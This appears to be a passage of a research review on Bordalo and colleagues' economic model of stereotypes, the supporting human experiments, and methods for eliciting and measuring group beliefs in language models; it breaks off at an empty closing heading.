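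With the more precise shares of 17.4% and 13.1%, the believed share for Florida is 22.7%, almost a percentage point higher than with the rounded shares. An estimate of θ for two similar groups is therefore sensitive to small errors in the true figures.

Even if the gap in log-odds is tripled, a person would believe that far fewer than half of Floridians are elderly. To believe that half are, a person would need a θ of about 5, which makes the gap 11 times as large. Florida's reputation may be evidence that old age comes to mind easily, but it is weak evidence that people would give such a high percentage if asked.

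The same distortion in log-odds can produce very different errors in percentage points. Bordalo and colleagues discuss a disease that affects 5% of people and a test that detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The two groups are people who test positive, about 49% of whom are sick, and people who test negative, about 0.6% of whom are sick. With θ = 1, the believed shares become about 99% and almost zero. The error is about 50 points for people who test positive but less than one point for people who test negative, although both beliefs have moved equally far in log-odds.

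For the dog owners of the first section, with true shares of 30% and 20%, a θ of 1 gives believed shares of 42% and 13%, close to the exaggerated answer in that section's table. But θ can't be negative, so for a trait with two types, the model can produce only accurate or exaggerated gaps. Compressed or reversed gaps would therefore count against it. Invented differences would too, because when the true shares are equal, the model predicts accurate beliefs whatever the value of θ.

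### What the model leaves out

Bordalo and colleagues tested the model on people's beliefs about everyday objects and political groups. They acknowledge that distinctiveness is not the only thing that affects recall. Common types may also come to mind easily. People asked about a Democratic voter's occupation are more likely to think of a professor than of a professor of comparative literature because the second type is much rarer, though it may well be more distinctive of Democrats.

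To allow for this, Bordalo and colleagues propose an alternative measure of how easily a type comes to mind:

ease of recall = share in the target group / (share in the comparison group + k)

If *k* is zero, this is the true ratio. As *k* grows, the comparison group matters less and the type's share in the target group matters more. For Florida, old age is still the first type to come to mind when *k* = 0.05, but at *k* = 0.2 it is the 20–44 bracket, the state's largest. The model doesn't specify a value for *k*, so a researcher would have to estimate it.

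Another influence is *availability*, Kahneman and Tversky's term for how easily something comes to mind, for example because people have heard of it often or recently. In a 2014 version of the paper, Bordalo and colleagues write that after the September 11 attacks, an American asked about Arabs might have thought of terrorists before Bedouins. There are far more Bedouins than terrorists, and Bedouins are more distinctive of Arabs, so true ratios can't explain the mistake, but news coverage might. The researchers suggest that the alternative measure could partly account for repeated exposure, but they don't offer a full model of availability.

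The list of types also has to come from outside the model. A survey question with fixed answers provides this list, but an open question does not. How much the choice of types matters depends on the weighting rule. The 2014 version divides age into three brackets instead of four, with slightly different data. If people recall only the top two types, the believed share of elderly Floridians is 23% with three brackets and 39% with four. If the weight is the true ratio and θ is 1, the shares are 24% and 23%. Merging all the younger brackets of the four-bracket table into one also hardly changes the result under this second rule.

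The choice of comparison group is harder to deal with, because it can change the result under any of the rules. Sometimes the question implies one. If not, Bordalo and colleagues use everyone else in the relevant population, but they have no theory of which group people have in mind. They suggest that red hair is distinctive of the Irish compared with other Europeans, but that Catholicism is more distinctive when the comparison is with the Scots, who have a similar share of redheads.

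The comparison group can reverse the direction of the predicted error. If people compare Florida, where 17% of residents are elderly, with a population that is 13% elderly, the model with θ = 1 predicts that they will overestimate Florida's share as 22%. If they instead compare it with a retirement region that is 20% elderly, the model predicts that they will underestimate the share as 14%.

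## Evidence from people, and whether the explanation carries over to language models

If the economic model is right, changing the comparison group should change people's beliefs about a target group that stays the same. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with cartoon characters in colored T-shirts, because neither prejudice nor news coverage could have shaped anyone's beliefs about them.

### The T-shirt experiment

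Participants saw 25 girls next to 25 boys for 15 seconds, long enough to notice differences but not to memorize the numbers. After a few unrelated questions, they said which shirt color was most common in each group and estimated how many shirts of each color they had seen. They earned money for accurate answers.

The girls always wore 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the control condition, the boys wore the same mix, so neither color was distinctive. In the other condition, the boys wore 13 purple shirts and 12 blue ones, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. The researchers swapped the colors' roles between participants so that the result would not depend on a particular color.

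Among 301 participants, the share who named the less frequent color as the most common rose from 35% in the control condition to 46% when that color was distinctive. Each group had one more purple shirt than green or blue ones. On average, control participants estimated that it had 0.54 more, while those who saw the distinctive color estimated that it had 0.72 fewer.

The researchers assigned participants to the conditions at random, so the comparison group is the likely cause. Seeing more green can't explain the result, because dressing the boys in blue cut the number of green shirts on the screen from 24 to 12.

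The effect was small, though. The believed difference moved by 1.26 shirts, equivalent to mistaking the color of about 0.6 shirts out of 25. A near tie is also easy to overturn, and under the rule that discounts types by rank, green overtakes purple once δ falls below 12/13, or about 0.92. The experiment also can't be used to estimate θ, because no boy wore green, so the true ratio is undefined.

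Bordalo and colleagues arrived at this design after getting weaker results with other objects. In one version, 9 of the 25 red shapes were always triangles, while the blue comparison group had either 8 triangles or 2. Online, 18% of participants thought triangles were the most common red shape when the blue group had 8 triangles, and 24% thought so when it had 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a Stanford laboratory, the share fell from 33% to 27%. Participants there had taken loose shapes out of an envelope, so the researchers suspected that they remembered the total number of triangles rather than two separate groups. A version with vehicles gave a larger effect, from 22% to 40%, but had only 57 participants.

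The four designs of this kind had 741 participants in six samples. In the pooled data, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to name the less frequent type as the most common when it was distinctive. The difference was in the predicted direction in five of the six samples.

The evidence was weaker for types with a natural order. In two further designs, with 402 participants, the researchers tested whether people more often judge that the target group has the higher average when its distinctive types are at the top of the scale. They did, again by 9.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.062), and it was in the predicted direction in only three of the five samples. The economic model's predictions for these designs also depended more on the weighting rule.

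### Beliefs about liberals and conservatives

Bordalo and colleagues used two existing US surveys for evidence on real groups. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 questions about morality on a scale from 1 to 6. For each question, some gave their own answer and others guessed how a typical liberal or conservative would answer. The second was the American National Election Survey, in which more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012 placed themselves and the two main parties on a scale from 1 to 7 on ten issues, such as government spending. Most issues appeared in several years, which gave 66 combinations of issue and year.

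The believed gap between the two sides was larger than the true gap in 109 of the 111 cases, by an average of 0.62 scale points. This is strong evidence of exaggeration. Its one weakness is that in the election survey, the beliefs concerned the parties, but the true figures came from respondents who called themselves liberal or conservative. A party's program may be further from the center than these respondents' views. The morality survey doesn't have this mismatch, and its average exaggeration was slightly larger, at 0.66 points compared with 0.59 in the election survey.

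Exaggeration alone doesn't show that people judge one group by contrast with the other. The previous section's formula for averages more specifically predicts that people's estimate of a group's mean will equal (1 + γ) times its true mean minus γ times the other group's true mean.

If people's beliefs about a group were accurate, the other group's mean would make no difference. According to the formula, if conservatives' true position on an issue stays the same, people should think conservatives are less conservative when liberals are more conservative. The researchers tested this with regressions, which estimate how the believed mean changes with one group's true mean while holding the other's constant. Higher numbers on the scale indicate more conservative positions.

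| Belief about | Survey | Coefficient on own true mean | Coefficient on other group's true mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Morality | 1.02 | −0.35 | 1.51 |
| Conservatives | Elections | 0.98 | −0.86 | 3.35 |
| Liberals | Morality | 0.99 | −0.21 | 0.69 |
| Liberals | Elections | 0.39 | −0.19 | 2.58 |

All four coefficients on the other group's mean are negative, as the formula predicts, and all but the last are statistically significant. Nobody could randomize the comparison group here, so this is weaker causal evidence than the T-shirt experiment, but it concerns beliefs that people actually hold.

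The sizes of the coefficients fit the formula less well. Its two coefficients add up to 1, so if both groups' true means were one point higher on some issue, the formula predicts that the believed mean would be one point higher too. The estimated pairs add up to only 0.67, 0.12, 0.78 and 0.20, and the fitted regressions also have a large constant, which the formula doesn't. Respondents may have based their answers partly on a fixed value, such as the middle of the scale. Errors in the estimates of the true means could also have shrunk the coefficients, and the formula is only an approximation.

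### The test of distinctive positions

The next test asks whether distinctive positions account for the exaggeration. Bordalo and colleagues split the scale into an upper tail, consisting of its three most conservative positions, and the rest. They then calculated a true ratio for the tail:

R = share of conservatives in the tail / share of liberals in the tail

Suppose that people give roughly the same weight to all the positions within each part of the scale. If they give the tail too much weight, some of the believed distribution moves into it from the lower part. The believed mean then rises by the share that moves times the distance between the average positions of the two parts. For small differences between the groups, this leads to two equations:

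believed conservative mean = true conservative mean + λ₁ × (R − 1)

believed liberal mean = true liberal mean − λ₂ × (R − 1)

λ₁ and λ₂ (lambdas) are positive constants. If 40% of conservatives and 20% of liberals are in the tail, R is 2, so people place conservatives λ₁ points too high and liberals λ₂ points too low. If the two shares are equal, R is 1 and beliefs are accurate.

The estimates of λ₁ were 0.19 in the morality survey and 0.55 in the election survey. The estimates of λ₂ were 0.14 and 0.12, respectively, with the 0.12 only marginally significant. Both groups' believed positions therefore moved in the predicted directions. But R also tends to be high when the two means are far apart, so these regressions can't fully distinguish overweighting of distinctive positions from a general tendency to exaggerate the difference between the groups.

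The result could also arise if people give too much weight to common positions, since the distinctive tail is often the most common part of the scale. However, it held when the researchers controlled for how common the tail positions were. They also tried predicting beliefs from only a group's most distinctive positions or only its most common ones. Keeping the four or five most distinctive positions predicted beliefs better than keeping any number of the most common ones, and better than assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. On scales of six or seven positions, people therefore neglect only the few least distinctive ones, a mild distortion.

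Two questions from the morality survey illustrate the difference. One was whether it can ever be right to kill a human being. Conservatives' most common answer was also their most distinctive one, and the believed mean was only 0.09 points from the true one. The other was how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Conservatives' most distinctive answers were "slightly relevant" and "not at all relevant", but neither was their most common one, and the believed mean was off by 1.06 points.

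### Rival explanations of misjudged shares

People can also misjudge shares without comparing groups. Brian Guay and colleagues attribute misjudged group sizes to a general pull of uncertain estimates toward a middle value. People who aren't sure of a figure hedge, so their estimates of small shares are too high and those of large shares too low. A simple version in log-odds is:

believed log-odds = w × true log-odds + (1 − w) × log-odds of the middle value

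Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. The table below applies this rule to the Florida example, with a middle value of 50% and *w* = 0.6, and compares it with the economic model. The last row applies the pull to the economic model's figures.

| | Florida, 65 and over | US, 65 and over | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 17.4% | 13.1% | 4.3 points | 1.33 |
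| Economic model, θ = 1 | 22.7% | 9.7% | 13.0 points | 2.33 |
| Pull toward 50%, *w* = 0.6 | 28.2% | 24.3% | 3.9 points | 1.16 |
| Both | 32.4% | 20.8% | 11.6 points | 1.56 |

Both explanations predict that people overestimate the share of elderly Floridians, so an overestimate alone is not evidence of stereotyping. For the United States as a whole, the economic model predicts an underestimate and the pull predicts another overestimate. The pull also shrinks the gap in log-odds by a factor of *w*, while the economic model widens it by a factor of 1 + 2θ.

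Percentage points are a less reliable guide. With the same *w*, true shares of 2% and 1% become 8.8% and 6.0%, so the gap nearly triples in percentage points while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.48. If both tendencies are present, the gap in log-odds is multiplied by *w* × (1 + 2θ). With *w* = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, this factor is exactly 1, so two substantial distortions would cancel and the gap would look accurate.

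Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2019), in *Beliefs about Gender*, separated the effect of stereotypes on people's estimates of performance from the effect of question difficulty. Participants at three US universities took multiple-choice quizzes on subjects such as mathematics, cooking and cars, and estimated how well they and a partner had done. They generally overestimated performance, especially on hard questions. This error depends on how hard the question is, while the economic model ties a stereotype to the difference between men and women in the whole subject. Comparing easy and hard mathematics questions therefore shows the effect of difficulty, and comparing equally hard questions in mathematics and verbal skills shows the effect of the stereotype.

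Stereotypes affected participants' estimates even after accounting for question difficulty. In subjects where men outperformed women by five percentage points, participants' estimates of women's performance were 0.7 to 2.4 points lower than women's true ability and question difficulty would explain, which corresponds to a γ between 0.14 and 0.48 in the formula for averages. Their estimates of men's performance were 0.1 to 2.3 points too high by the same measure. People overestimate most in subjects that are hard for their own gender, and stereotypes lower their confidence in those same subjects. The effects of difficulty and stereotypes therefore partly offset each other, so a study that ignored difficulty could miss the second effect.

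Alternatively, people may know the facts about a group but misread the evidence about its members. In *Seeing What Is Representative*, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) gave fictitious people scores between 1 and 100. The average score was 60 in an orange group and 40 in a green group, and participants could see both distributions on the screen. They learned a person's group, saw one dot per point of that person's score for a split second, and then estimated the score. They overestimated the scores of orange members and underestimated those of green members.

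Esponda and colleagues' explanation is that participants saw what was distinctive of the group. In their model, the perceived number of dots shifts by:

s × [ n / (n + v) ] × (mean of the person's group − mean of the other group)

Here *s* is the strength of the bias, *n* is the variance of the errors in perceiving the dots, and *v* is the variance of scores within a group. If *n* and *v* are equal and *s* is 0.2, participants see two dots too many for an orange member and two too few for a green one. The shift gets smaller as the evidence gets clearer.

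Unlike the economic model of group beliefs, this explanation predicts that the order of information matters. When participants saw the dots before learning the group, the bias disappeared with practice. It was also absent among participants who judged members of only one group, which supports the idea that contrast causes the bias. A researcher who asked only about percentages would miss this bias, because the participants' beliefs about the groups could be accurate.

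### Possible causes in a language model

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* repeated the party survey on language models. If a language model's answers show the same exaggeration, the cause may still be different. The economic model assumes uneven recall, and a language model's calculation of the next token need not include anything like it. A language model could arrive at the same pattern in at least three other ways.

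The first is the training text. Writers mention what sets a group apart more often than what it shares with everyone else, so a language model may learn how often writers mention a trait rather than how many people have it. Writers also hold stereotypes, which a language model could reproduce without any tendency to exaggerate. If text is the cause, the errors should follow a group's reputation, even where the true ratio is close to 1. A language model could then show a difference where none exists, which the economic model rules out for traits with two types.

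The second is the prompt, because a question that names a group, and especially one that names two, may lead a language model to imitate texts that contrast groups. If so, the exaggeration should shrink when the prompt doesn't mention a comparison group and change when it names a different one. This would be the closest parallel to the experiments on people, although the cause would be different.

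The third is the training that follows the initial learning from text, in which developers commonly use human ratings of answers to adjust a language model's behavior. Raters may prefer confident, vivid descriptions, which would increase exaggeration, or cautious ones that play down differences, which would produce compression. Comparing the same language model before and after this stage could show its effect.

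There is little evidence on these causes, and most of it is indirect. *Meaningless is better* (2024) found that language models did better on reasoning tasks when the researchers replaced words likely to trigger a bias with meaningless strings of characters. This suggests that associations between words caused some of the errors, but the tasks did not involve estimating what share of a group has a trait.

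### Tests of the heuristic in language models

Most tests of the representativeness heuristic in language models have used puzzles about individuals. In the best known, Kahneman and Tversky's Linda problem, Linda is a single, outspoken and very bright philosophy graduate, and the reader must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer because it fits the description better. This is an error, known as the *conjunction fallacy*, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more likely.

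Early results depended heavily on the wording. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a new version of the problem, because the original was probably in its training data. The prompt described a woman with a colorful coat reading in a café and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. People answered correctly more often than GPT-3.5. In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024), the systems made no errors on variants that changed the main character's name, but they committed the fallacy again when the researchers changed the sentence structure and formulation of the problem. The correct answers may therefore have come from recognizing a famous puzzle.

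Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, described a shy, helpful man named Steve to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. All three chose librarian as his most likely occupation from a list of five. The researchers counted this as an error, on the grounds that all five occupations were equally likely without further information. That standard is doubtful, because some occupations are far more common than others and a description of someone's personality may carry some information about their job.

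Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) ran a clearer test in *CBEVAL*. They asked language models whether a man who is excellent at mental arithmetic is more likely to be a police officer or a winner of the Fields Medal, which only a few dozen mathematicians have ever won. Most chose the medalist. GPT-4o correctly chose the police officer, but its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, did not. The researchers suggested skewed training data as one possible cause but did not test this.

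Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) also found a difference between large and small versions in a broader comparison, *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They put ten classic questions about beliefs, 100 times each, to twelve language models: an advanced large model, a smaller version and an older model from each of four families. The advanced large models gave more correct answers and fewer of the errors typical of people. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly correct on all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Among the other advanced large models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were mostly correct on eight and Llama 3 70B on five.

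Five of the ten questions concern errors that psychologists attribute to representativeness: the conjunction fallacy, the neglect of base rates and three forms of the neglect of sample size. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly correct on all five, and the other three large models were mostly correct on four each. All four models avoided the conjunction fallacy every time. The large models therefore didn't simply share the human heuristic.

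This improvement didn't extend to every task. Bini and colleagues also had language models forecast a series of numbers in which each value depended partly on the one before. People tend to overestimate this dependence. The large models were nearly right when they forecast one step ahead, but overestimated the dependence as people do when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of process had produced the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

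Bini and colleagues conjecture that more training data and computing power help language models identify the statistically correct answer, but they did not test this. The twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results don't describe current ones. The questions also differ from those about groups, because a puzzle such as the Linda problem contains everything needed to answer it correctly, while a question about the share of Floridians who are elderly requires a fact that the question doesn't supply. A language model could solve every puzzle of this kind and still give exaggerated shares because the texts it learned from exaggerate them.

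### Describing answers and explaining them

The economic model's formulas can describe a language model's answers even if recall plays no part in producing them. A researcher can calculate the θ that best fits the stated shares and report, for example, that stated gaps are twice their true size in log-odds, which corresponds to a θ of 0.5. Used this way, θ can also be negative. A value of −0.25 means that stated gaps are half their true size, which fits the formula although the economic model can't explain it. The description fails only if the fitted values vary so much between traits that no single number summarizes them.

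Explaining the answers also requires evidence that the true ratios cause the distortion. If they do, changing only the comparison group should change the answers about the target group, as it did with the T-shirts. Even that result would not show that recall is uneven, because a prompt that encourages contrast could have the same effect.

The distinction affects how to correct the errors. Suppose two language models both have a θ of 0.5, one because prompts that name two groups lead it to contrast them and the other because its training text contains many exaggerated descriptions. Asking about each group separately would reduce the exaggeration in the first model but not in the second.

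## Getting a belief about a group out of a language model

To estimate θ for a language model, a researcher first needs the shares that the model gives for each group. Researchers can get these shares in several ways, which often produce different results even for the same model and question. An apparent exaggeration may therefore come from the method rather than the model.

### Five methods

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage of each type. One answer gives the whole distribution, and the method works with any model that can follow the format. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) used it but warned that the figures may be inaccurate or depend on the wording of the prompt, and that there is little theoretical reason to treat them as true probabilities.

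A researcher can also ask the model where a typical member of the group stands on a scale, as in the surveys of liberals and conservatives. The answer is a single number that can be used in the formula for group averages, but it doesn't show how much members differ. "Typical" could also mean either the average or the most common answer. If 60% of a group choose 1 on a seven-point scale and 40% choose 7, the average is 3.4 but the most common answer is 1. A model that answers 1 may represent the distribution correctly, but its error would be 2.4 points if scored against the average.

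In the third method, role-play, the model answers many times as a member of the group, and researchers count its answers. How much the answers vary depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and at lower values it favors the most likely tokens more strongly.

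Role-played answers often vary too little. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about the destinations of air travelers. When the model named one destination at a time, its answers were concentrated on very few places, although the distribution it stated was varied. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 barely reduced this difference. Written reasoning can make the problem worse. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that such reasoning narrowed the spread of simulated survey answers, perhaps because it commits the model to one justification.

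This lack of variety can exaggerate or hide a difference between groups. Suppose that 55% of group A and 45% of group B support a policy, and that a model always gives the majority answer of the group it is playing. It answers "yes" every time for group A and "no" every time for group B, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. For the dog owners, with true shares of 30% and 20%, it answers "no" every time for both groups, and the gap disappears.

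Reading token probabilities avoids repeated runs. The researcher labels the possible answers A, B, C and so on, and reads the probability the model gives each letter. If the model answers with the letter alone, these probabilities are the shares of answers that role-play at a temperature of 1 would approach over many runs. However, many providers release only the highest few probabilities, or none. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also notes that in models trained to follow instructions, the first token's probabilities often don't match the answer the model then writes.

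Finally, a researcher can have the model write stories or profiles of group members and count the traits that appear. The prompt doesn't need to mention the trait, so the model is less likely to give a guarded answer. But a story may leave the trait out. If 40 of 100 stories mention a pet and 24 of those pets are dogs, the share of dog owners could be 24% or 60%, depending on whether the researcher counts stories that don't mention a pet. Counts also reflect what is worth mentioning in a story, which may differ from what is common.

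Open-ended answers don't always give the share of a group that has a trait. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people and two models responded to the same material with words for objects, concepts and an emotion. The researchers tested how well a classifier could tell from these words which group a respondent belonged to. The classifier's accuracy shows how distinct the groups appear, but not what percentage of either has a trait. When people predicted another group's associations, they moderately exaggerated its real tendencies but preserved its variety. The models' stereotypes differed from people's in both content and size.

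### Comparing methods on the same model

The methods can disagree even when the prompt gives the model the correct figure. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models a biased coin's chance of landing heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities were far from the stated chance. The models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips.

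The researchers then compared the methods on surveys about politics, global issues and interest in books. They measured error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. An error of 0.25 means a quarter of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
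|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not measured |

Stated percentages had the smallest error for every model. Token probabilities did worse than giving every answer the same share, which has an error of 0.363. Part of the error in the sequences comes from their length, since even 30 random draws from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

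These models are old, but newer ones show a similar split. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities on the World Values Survey, using three models and 66 countries and regions. The two methods disagreed about the most common answer for 37% of questions. The token probabilities were much too concentrated, while the stated percentages were slightly too even.

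Percentages that are too even can match a group's opinion by coincidence. One model's stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in almost any other country, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia happens to be spread almost evenly over the possible answers, so an even guess matches it well. A model that gives similarly even percentages for every group will also understate the differences between groups.

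Liu and colleagues describe the stated percentages as what a model knows and the token probabilities as how it behaves. The second description is too broad, because a model may give a different answer if it writes out its reasoning first. They also propose a weighted average of the two distributions, which nearly always keeps the token probabilities' most likely answer and raises the error only slightly. For measuring beliefs, reporting both figures is better because an average hides the disagreement between them.

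The method that comes closest to the real shares may still exaggerate the gap between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared single role-played answers with stated distributions on the World Values Survey. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated a distribution instead of giving single answers, its distance from the real distribution fell from 0.274 to 0.037, where 0 is a perfect match. But group membership still explained too much of the variation in its answers, by a median of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for single answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the median excess fell from 13.6 points to 5.4. The medians cover slightly different sets of questions.

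### When the answer is exactly zero

Answers of zero, which make a ratio impossible to calculate, came up almost every time in an experiment by Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had given to people in 2019. (Their other experiments concern how models judge people who reason from such statistics.)

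The prompt described a man and a woman who work at the same US hospital. One is a doctor and the other a nurse, but the prompt didn't reveal which. Each session had three steps:

1. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor.
2. It learned that the man, or in half of the sessions the woman, had recently performed surgery, and estimated the chances again.
3. It estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery.

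The questions about surgery came first in half of the sessions. Each model completed 420 sessions at a temperature of 1, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 294 people.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors who perform surgery (mean) | 60% | 38% | 27% |
| Female doctors who perform surgery (mean) | 47% | 33% | 22% |
| Nurses who perform surgery (mean, either sex) | 16% | below 0.1% | 0% |
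| Answers of exactly zero for nurses | 34.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Chance that the man is the doctor (median), surgery questions last | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| Same, surgery questions first | 75% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance that the person who performed surgery is the doctor (median), surgery questions last | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Same, surgery questions first | 84% | 95% | 100% |

The ratio of the doctors' share to the nurses' share is infinite in almost every session with a model and in about a third of the human answers. Nurses generally assist at operations and don't perform them, so their true share may be close to zero, and an infinite ratio isn't evidence of exaggeration here. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models applied a rigid rule, while people gave graded estimates.

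The order of the questions had a large effect on Claude. When Claude was asked first who the doctor was, its median answer was an even chance. After the questions about surgery, it gave the man a 71% chance. A researcher who used only one order would have found either no gender difference or a large one. People's median rose by only five points. GPT-4o's median fell by three points while its mean rose by one, so GPT-4o showed no clear shift.

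The answers of zero also conflict with other answers. If no nurse performs surgery, the chance that the doctor performed it should be 100%. Claude gave exactly 100% in 63% of sessions, including every session where the surgery questions came first, but GPT-4o did so in only 6%.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the share of nurses who have performed surgery that GPT-4o's other answers imply. When the man had performed surgery, GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that he was the doctor rose from 73% to 95%. The odds rose from 2.7 to 19, a factor of 7, so surgery should be 7 times as common among male doctors as among male nurses. GPT-4o's median estimate of the share of male doctors who have performed surgery was 34%, which implies about 5% for male nurses. When the woman had performed surgery, the estimated probability that she was the doctor rose from 27% to 95%, and the odds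 rose by a factor of 51. The median for female doctors was 20%, which implies only 0.4% for female nurses. Combining medians gives rough results, but a twelvefold difference between male and female nurses suggests that 95% was a stock answer rather than a calculated one, so the implied shares are no better than the zeros.

### Repairing infinite ratios

A common repair is to add a small constant *c* to both shares:

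adjusted ratio = (p + c) / (q + c)

If *q* is zero, the result is 1 + *p*/*c*, so its size depends largely on the constant the researcher chooses. The table shows the effect on Claude's average answers for male doctors and nurses, and on two pairs of shares that don't need a repair.

| Shares | No constant | c = 0.1 points | c = 1 point | c = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% and 0% | undefined | 271 | 28 | 6.4 |
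| 30% and 20% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| 2% and 1% | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.17 |

The constant also pulls every other ratio toward 1, most strongly for rare types. The true ratios therefore need the same constant. If a researcher adjusts only the believed ratios, an accurate belief about a rare type will look compressed.

Dropping the zeros is worse, because it removes the answers with the largest relative differences. In this experiment, it would keep 192 of the 294 people, three of GPT-4o's 420 sessions and none of Claude's.

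When role-played answers produce a zero, a more principled repair is to add half an answer to the count of "yes" and half to the count of "no". Zero out of 100 then becomes about 0.5% and zero out of 1,000 about 0.05%, so the adjustment shrinks as the number of answers grows. This repair doesn't work when the model directly states a percentage of zero, because there are no counts to adjust. Asking how many nurses in 10,000 perform surgery may show whether the model was rounding. If it still answers zero, reporting the gap in percentage points is safer than reporting a ratio.

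### Refusals and answers that appear fair

A model may also give no figure. GPT-4o refused to estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery when this was the first question, but answered when asked at the end of the conversation. The refusals stopped after Vitali and Banaji told it to give its best guess without worrying about a source.

Unusable answers can also distort a comparison of methods. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were invalid when it had to state distributions for the World Values Survey. The valid 15% may not be typical. If a model refuses more often for one group or for unflattering traits, leaving out the refusals or replacing them with 0% or 50% will bias the measured gap. Researchers should report the refusal rate for each group and trait.

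Even when the model answers, its answer may reflect training to appear fair, just as people may avoid unflattering answers. One remedy for people is the *vignette survey*, in which respondents judge short descriptions of fictional people who differ in several ways at once. This makes the survey's purpose less obvious, so respondents are more likely to reveal a bias they would hide if asked directly.

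Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, tested whether this remedy also works on language models. They gave four vignette surveys to eleven models and to about 500 people per survey. In one survey, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points and trans men 0.20 points lower than men who were otherwise the same. Before instruction training, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 similarly rated trans women 0.18 points and trans men 0.21 points lower. After that training, it rated both groups 0.05 points higher than men.

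The indirect questions therefore didn't remove socially desirable answers from the models. To check whether the models really favored marginalized groups, Weeber and colleagues also had them answer multiple-choice questions and continue the openings of Wikipedia texts. The models' choices still mostly followed stereotypes, and the texts they wrote about African Americans were more toxic than those about European Americans. The researchers suggest that explicit words such as "trans" trigger responses learned in later training.

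That explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers didn't vary the training themselves, and the models without instruction training often gave unusable answers. The training also had inconsistent effects. On the multiple-choice questions, the overall bias score rose from 2.2 to 11.9 in Mistral but fell from 12.0 to 4.3 in the smallest Qwen model.

The vignettes also asked for judgments rather than facts about groups, so the result may not apply when a model is asked what share of a group has a trait. If it does apply, the gaps between groups in the model's answers should be compressed or reversed for sensitive traits such as crime, but not for neutral ones such as dog ownership. A researcher could check this by including both kinds of trait.

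### Asking for several estimates at once

Averaging several guesses by the same person can be more accurate than relying on one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether the same is true of a model that gives several estimates in one answer. Four models attempted two kinds of problems with known solutions. In one, they had to update a probability with Bayes' rule. In the other, they had to find the combined success rate of two groups, given either the groups' success rates or their failure rates. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

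| Request | Error in updating | Error in combined rate | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic written out | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates and averaging them nearly eliminated the errors on the combined rates but made the updating errors worse. Asking for a weight for each estimate increased both kinds of error. Averaging the same answers with or without the weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from the models writing worse estimates when asked for weights.

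The scale mattered too. In a related test, the average error rose by 7 to 12 points when Jhang had models answer on a scale of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100.

Writing out the arithmetic worked best, but it can't supply a missing fact. Several estimates in one answer can't replace separate runs, because the model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context.

### Minimum checks

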